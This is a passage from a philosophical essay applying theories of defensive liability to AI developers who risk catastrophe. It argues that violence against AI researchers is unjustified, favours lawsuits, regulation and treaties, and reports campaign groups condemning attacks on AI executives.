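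Bowen and Goodrich argue that Alma is liable anyway. If we had to harm her slightly to stop her, she could hardly claim compensation. And if we could stop her by harming either her or Bea, a bystander, to the same degree, we ought to harm Alma. A lesser-evil justification wouldn't explain this preference, since the harm and the benefit would be the same either way.

An AI developer could face Alma's choice. Suppose a system would make everyone alive today richer, but would gradually leave a few companies in control of almost everything. People living three centuries from now would have lives worth living, but much less freedom than other people would have had if the developer had waited. The system would change where people work and whom they meet, so it would soon change who was born. On Quong's account, the developer would not be liable for the loss of freedom if building the system wronged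 no one, but on Bowen and Goodrich's view, the developer could be.

Some philosophers would say the developer does wrong these future people, perhaps because they have a right to a certain standard of life. Quong could then hold the developer liable without changing his account. Other philosophers think Alma does nothing wrong, though Bowen and Goodrich call this perhaps the most "incredible" way of resolving the problem. If she does nothing wrong, neither view would make her liable.

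Bowen and Goodrich also suggest that someone who chooses to cause human extinction might be liable without wronging anyone. Killing everyone would plainly wrong the people killed, but extinction need not involve killing. For example, a developer might release AI companions so appealing that fewer and fewer people want children, until the last generation dies peacefully of old age. Everyone involved would have made their own choices, and the children they didn't have would never have existed, so those children could have no complaint. If releasing the companions was still seriously wrong, Quong's account can't explain how it could make the developer liable.

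Counting future people could also help the Candid Developer's case. Suppose the developer says success would let a trillion extra people live good lives. If we counted those lives like any others, they could outweigh even a 90 percent chance of killing everyone alive today. Bowen and Goodrich accept that a large enough gain in well-being might justify harming someone who is not liable, so they can't reject this argument just by appealing to people's rights.

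One could reply that a lesser-evil justification has to prevent harm, and that not existing doesn't harm anybody. The developer then couldn't justify killing actual people by appealing to a trillion possible ones. But this reply would also make it harder to explain why the companions were so bad. Perhaps the loss of future generations can make an act wrong even though creating them can't justify violating anyone's rights. This view is attractive, but it needs a defence, since the same future lives are at stake in both cases.

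## What would follow if a developer were liable?

Even if the Heedless Developer or the Candid Developer were liable, it would still be wrong to attack the people who work there. If someone is liable to a harm, imposing it to avert a threat doesn't wrong them. But the harm can be needless, excessive or useless, and violence against AI researchers would normally be all three.

### Too early or too late

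On Quong's account, nobody becomes liable just by taking a risk, because condition (c) requires that someone face a threat, or an apparent threat, to their rights. Frowe likewise thinks that risk-takers are liable only when the risk would otherwise turn into harm. For example, a pedestrian may defend herself against a car that is skidding towards her, but she may not attack drivers in a car park just because driving is risky. This restriction answers Quong's objection that the moral responsibility account would make you liable for voting for a party that might go on to do serious wrong, or make a Red Cross doctor liable for saving a soldier who might do the same.

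For most of an AI project's life, the dangerous system doesn't exist yet. The company may find a fault and abandon it, or a regulator may block its release. Suppose that 100 projects each have a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Someone who attacked all 100 developers at the start would, on average, be attacking 99 whose systems would never have caused one.

Van der Vossen (2016), in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, objects to an earlier version of Quong's account because waiting is dangerous. For example, a hitman aims at his target and pulls the trigger, but the gun jams. He poses no actual threat until he repairs it, yet it would be unreasonable to make his target wait until then. The version in Quong's book can handle this case because it covers apparent threats, such as Albert's bluff with the unloaded gun.

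But the hitman is a poor model for an AI developer. He has already tried to kill someone, whereas an AI project kills nobody if it succeeds. Van der Vossen's own view requires good reason to believe either that a person is about to violate someone's rights, or that they have culpably done something that would violate them if it worked. Training a system that might later prove dangerous doesn't normally meet either condition.

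A developer also doesn't pose an apparent threat just by talking about the danger. Albert gives Betty evidence that he is about to shoot her. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone gives people a reason to worry about the technology, but no evidence that a particular project is about to kill them. Similarly, a surgeon doesn't threaten your life by telling you that an operation carries a 5 percent risk of death.

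Once a system is out of control and killing people, condition (c) is clearly met, but harming the developer probably wouldn't stop the system by then. Earlier, there might be a time when a developer is about to release a system that will kill people unless someone intervenes. Even if outsiders could recognise that moment, the way to prevent the deaths would be to stop the release.

### What violence would achieve

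The necessity requirement protects even a liable attacker. In *Rescue and Necessity*, Joseph and Pummer (2023) say that if a small grenade would stop him, you may not use a large one, even if either would be proportionate.

Quong bases this requirement on a duty of rescue. He thinks even wrongdoers keep a right to be rescued from serious harm when the burden on the rescuer would be only moderate. If Betty can escape from Albert by leaving a party, she must leave rather than kill him. People who fear an AI system can sue its developer, lobby for a law or publish evidence of the danger. These steps take time and money, but that burden is much smaller than the loss of a life.

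Even if lawful means failed, violence wouldn't be necessary unless it would work. Yudkowsky (2026) believes that AI is on course to kill everyone, but argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence couldn't prevent it. If the head of an AI laboratory tried to close it, the owners would find a new head. If a government ruined one company, the company's rivals would buy the chips. If one researcher never made a discovery, another would make it a few months later. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research therefore wouldn't save 5 percent of humanity.

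This also answers people who say that anyone who believed in the danger would resort to violence. Yudkowsky compares their argument to asking how sure you must be that your child has cancer before you start killing puppies. How sure you are doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

A researcher can't avoid liability by pointing out that they are replaceable. In the Bathtub case, each of the 110 helpers may lose some protection even though the victim would have drowned without that helper's litre of water. But stopping one helper does nothing for the victim if the other 109 carry on. Likewise, harming a replaceable researcher can't be defensive, because the dangerous project would continue without them.

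Someone might claim a lesser-evil justification for killing one researcher, liable or not, because eight billion lives are at stake. But an engineer may divert a trolley toward one workman only because this saves five other people. If the trolley would hit the five anyway, he would just be killing the workman. Killing the researcher likewise can't be justified as the lesser evil unless it would prevent the catastrophe.

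*You can't trust violence*, an essay by an opponent of the AI companies' conduct, argues that terrorism would backfire because it would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and make public oversight and international cooperation harder. The essay cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which suggests that nonviolent movements are generally more successful, but notes that they studied campaigns for independence or regime change. Their findings are therefore weaker evidence about campaigns for a particular policy. Still, anyone who claims that violence is necessary, even just to buy time, has to show that it would work better than the alternatives, and this research doesn't support that.

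Joseph and Pummer describe a case that counts against attacking one developer to frighten others into stopping. Albert is trying to sever Betty's arm, while a runaway trolley unconnected to him is about to sever her legs. She can press a button that stops him by severing his finger, or another that severs his whole arm but also moves her out of the trolley's way. Joseph and Pummer think she is not permitted to press the second button, because Albert has lost his protection only against harm that prevents threats he is responsible for or intends. If they are right, a developer who is liable because of one system is not liable to harm meant to stop other companies' systems.

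Proportionality also rules out attacks that prevent no harm, because the harm they do can't be proportionate to the good they achieve. Such attacks may well hurt people who aren't liable. A fire at an office, for example, endangers cleaners, neighbours and firefighters.

An attacker would also have to identify someone who is liable. Van der Vossen imagines a group of 100 people, of whom 90 are about to kill five innocent people and the other ten are innocent. Annie can't tell them apart. She may not kill one at random, even though her victim would have a 90 percent chance of being liable. An AI company's staff are even harder to judge, because some of them may be working to make its systems safe. Outsiders rarely know what evidence each person had, and on Quong's account, an outsider who mistakenly attacked someone who wasn't liable would become liable, as Resident does.

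### Sincere researchers

The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that necessity works differently when an attacker is honestly mistaken. She begins with a case of Quong's in which Betty knows that Albert will assault her if she goes to a party, and that she will then have to kill him to survive. Quong thinks she may go. Albert can't demand that she stay at home, because the party is dangerous for her only if he chooses, without justification, to attack her. Fabre agrees, because it would be outrageous to tell victims of domestic abuse that they wrong their abusers by not avoiding them.

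In Fabre's next version of the case, Betty has an identical twin, Carla, who has attacked Albert several times and threatened to kill him when she next sees him. Albert has never heard of Betty. If she comes to the party, he will blamelessly take her for Carla and attack. Fabre thinks that if Betty knows all this and could easily stay at home, she wrongs Albert by going and then killing him. She argues that we owe it to one another not to expose people to the risk of doing something terrible by mistake. If Albert killed Betty, he would probably feel remorse for the rest of his life. Fabre is also inclined to think that Betty must accept a greater burden to spare the mistaken Albert than to spare a culpable one.

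Fabre isn't writing about AI, but her argument seems to protect some researchers whom Quong holds liable. One example is the company that relied on forged consent forms for its insulin pumps, which is liable on Quong's account because it acted as if its patients had waived a right. But the company did its best and would be horrified to learn the truth. Anyone who knew about the forgery should put up with considerable trouble to stop the company without harming its staff.

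If a researcher is mistaken, the obvious response is to tell her. There is no time to explain the mistake to Albert in Fabre's cases, but there is usually time to send a researcher a test result or ask an independent laboratory to check her system.

It is less clear how far the argument protects the Heedless Developer, who is sincere but has ignored good warnings. Yudkowsky describes the founders of AI companies as people selected for being blind to the difficulties and deaf to explanations. Someone like that may be to blame for staying mistaken. Fabre's stricter demand might then not apply, but the ordinary necessity requirement, which protects even murderers, still would.

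### When nobody is liable

The Reassured Developer is not liable on Quong's account, even if the system is about to kill people. The potential victims would then have to rely on the agent-relative prerogative, which lets people give their own lives extra weight. Since an AI catastrophe might threaten everyone, the prerogative may seem to permit everyone to attack developers.

The pedestrian may use force to stop the careful driver's car from hitting her, but Frowe points out that she may not kill him to stop him from setting off. The prerogative to put one's own life first is therefore no more use than liability against a project that might become dangerous later. It also doesn't exempt anyone from the necessity requirement. If a system is about to kill people and an operator can shut it down, the operator should do so, and doesn't need the prerogative to justify it.

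Parry, in *The Scope of the Means Principle*, explains that the standard worry about such prerogatives is that they permit too much killing of innocent people. One of Quong's safeguards is that the extra weight is limited, so people can't sacrifice any number of others to save themselves. The other is the *means principle*. Roughly, you may not harm someone in a way that uses their body or property, unless they have consented or have a duty to bear the harm. Quong's test is whether your act could succeed if the person and their property weren't there. Vaporising the falling man passes, because you would be safe from him if he weren't there. Using a bystander as a shield fails, and so does hurting a researcher to frighten her colleagues, since without her there would be nothing to frighten them with.

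The prerogative also gives a potential victim no advantage over the developer, because the developer may fight back if neither is liable. It gives third parties no reason to side with the victim.

### Lawful means

Quong's account can support much more than self-defence. It rests on a theory of what people can reasonably demand of each other, and they can make demands long before anyone is about to die. If people can reasonably demand that a developer not release a system, the developer has no right to release it. A court can then forbid the release without showing that the developer has forfeited any rights.

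Law also avoids many of the problems with private force. A rule can apply to every company, so it doesn't matter that each is replaceable. A court can demand a company's records instead of guessing what its staff knew. If the court makes a mistake, the company loses time and money and can appeal, whereas killing a researcher can't be undone. Law can even restrict developers who would never be liable, just as speed limits apply to careful drivers.

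People can sue instead of using force, as four nonprofit organisations did in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed under California law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The day after the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

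Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. For instance, it quotes the head of Anthropic putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. On Quong's account, such statements matter as evidence of what a developer had reason to believe. But an estimate about the future of AI in general doesn't settle what the evidence supported about a particular system, and some quotations are more than ten years old.

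Legislators could require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced system, instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. Such a rule would fit Quong's theory well because developers would have to produce evidence of safety while people can still refuse the risk.

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but that carries legal risks. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to prefer a public rule to a private deal. AI company employees have also sought government action. In July, they petitioned the US government to help slow the industry, according to Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments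 to slow down* (2026).

A national law would not cover systems built in other countries, which could be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky therefore wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a few data centres under international supervision. He accepts that the treaty would have to be backed by force, and that if diplomacy failed, states might have to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He distinguishes this from individual violence because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid the force by obeying it.

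That difference is important, but it doesn't show that such a strike would be justified. The strike could kill guards and technicians who weren't liable, so the states would need a lesser-evil justification. They would need strong evidence that the strike would prevent a much greater harm and that no less harmful action would prevent it.

### What campaigners say about violence

Organisations that want to stop or pause frontier AI have themselves rejected violence. In November 2025, after one member of the protest group Stop AI assaulted another, the group said in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* that it was "deeply committed to nonviolence" and that the attacker had betrayed its values. *You can't trust violence* notes that Stop AI's policy covers damage to property as well as attacks on people. In the same month, PauseAI US, which campaigns for a temporary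 halt to training the most powerful systems, also emphasised its commitment to nonviolence and said it did not work with Stop AI, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive with an incendiary weapon. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no role in the organisation and had taken part in none of its campaigns. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that Stop AI also condemned the violence. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter called for a pause in training, responded on the day of the attack. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called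 the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

As PauseAI pointed out, an organisation can't control everyone who shares its fears, but its members can pass on warnings. *You can't trust violence* begins with an example from 2025, when a former leader of Stop AI disappeared after indicating that he might attack OpenAI. The essay's author, who thinks AI companies are recklessly endangering everyone, phoned the companies to warn their security teams.

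A case of Parry's suggests that it would have been wrong for someone with those beliefs to keep quiet in the hope that an attack would slow the companies down. Billy is sliding on ice into the path of a trolley. Sarah could easily catch him, but she lets him go because his body will slow the trolley and save five people further along. Parry thinks this is wrong because Sarah uses Billy as a means, much as if she had pushed him. On Quong's view, the means principle covers a failure to help only if the victim has a right to be helped, and Parry doubts that Billy has such a right when five others need saving. But nobody's rescue depends on letting an attacker reach a researcher, and a telephone call takes almost no effort. The researcher therefore has a right to the warning, even if she is liable for what she is building.
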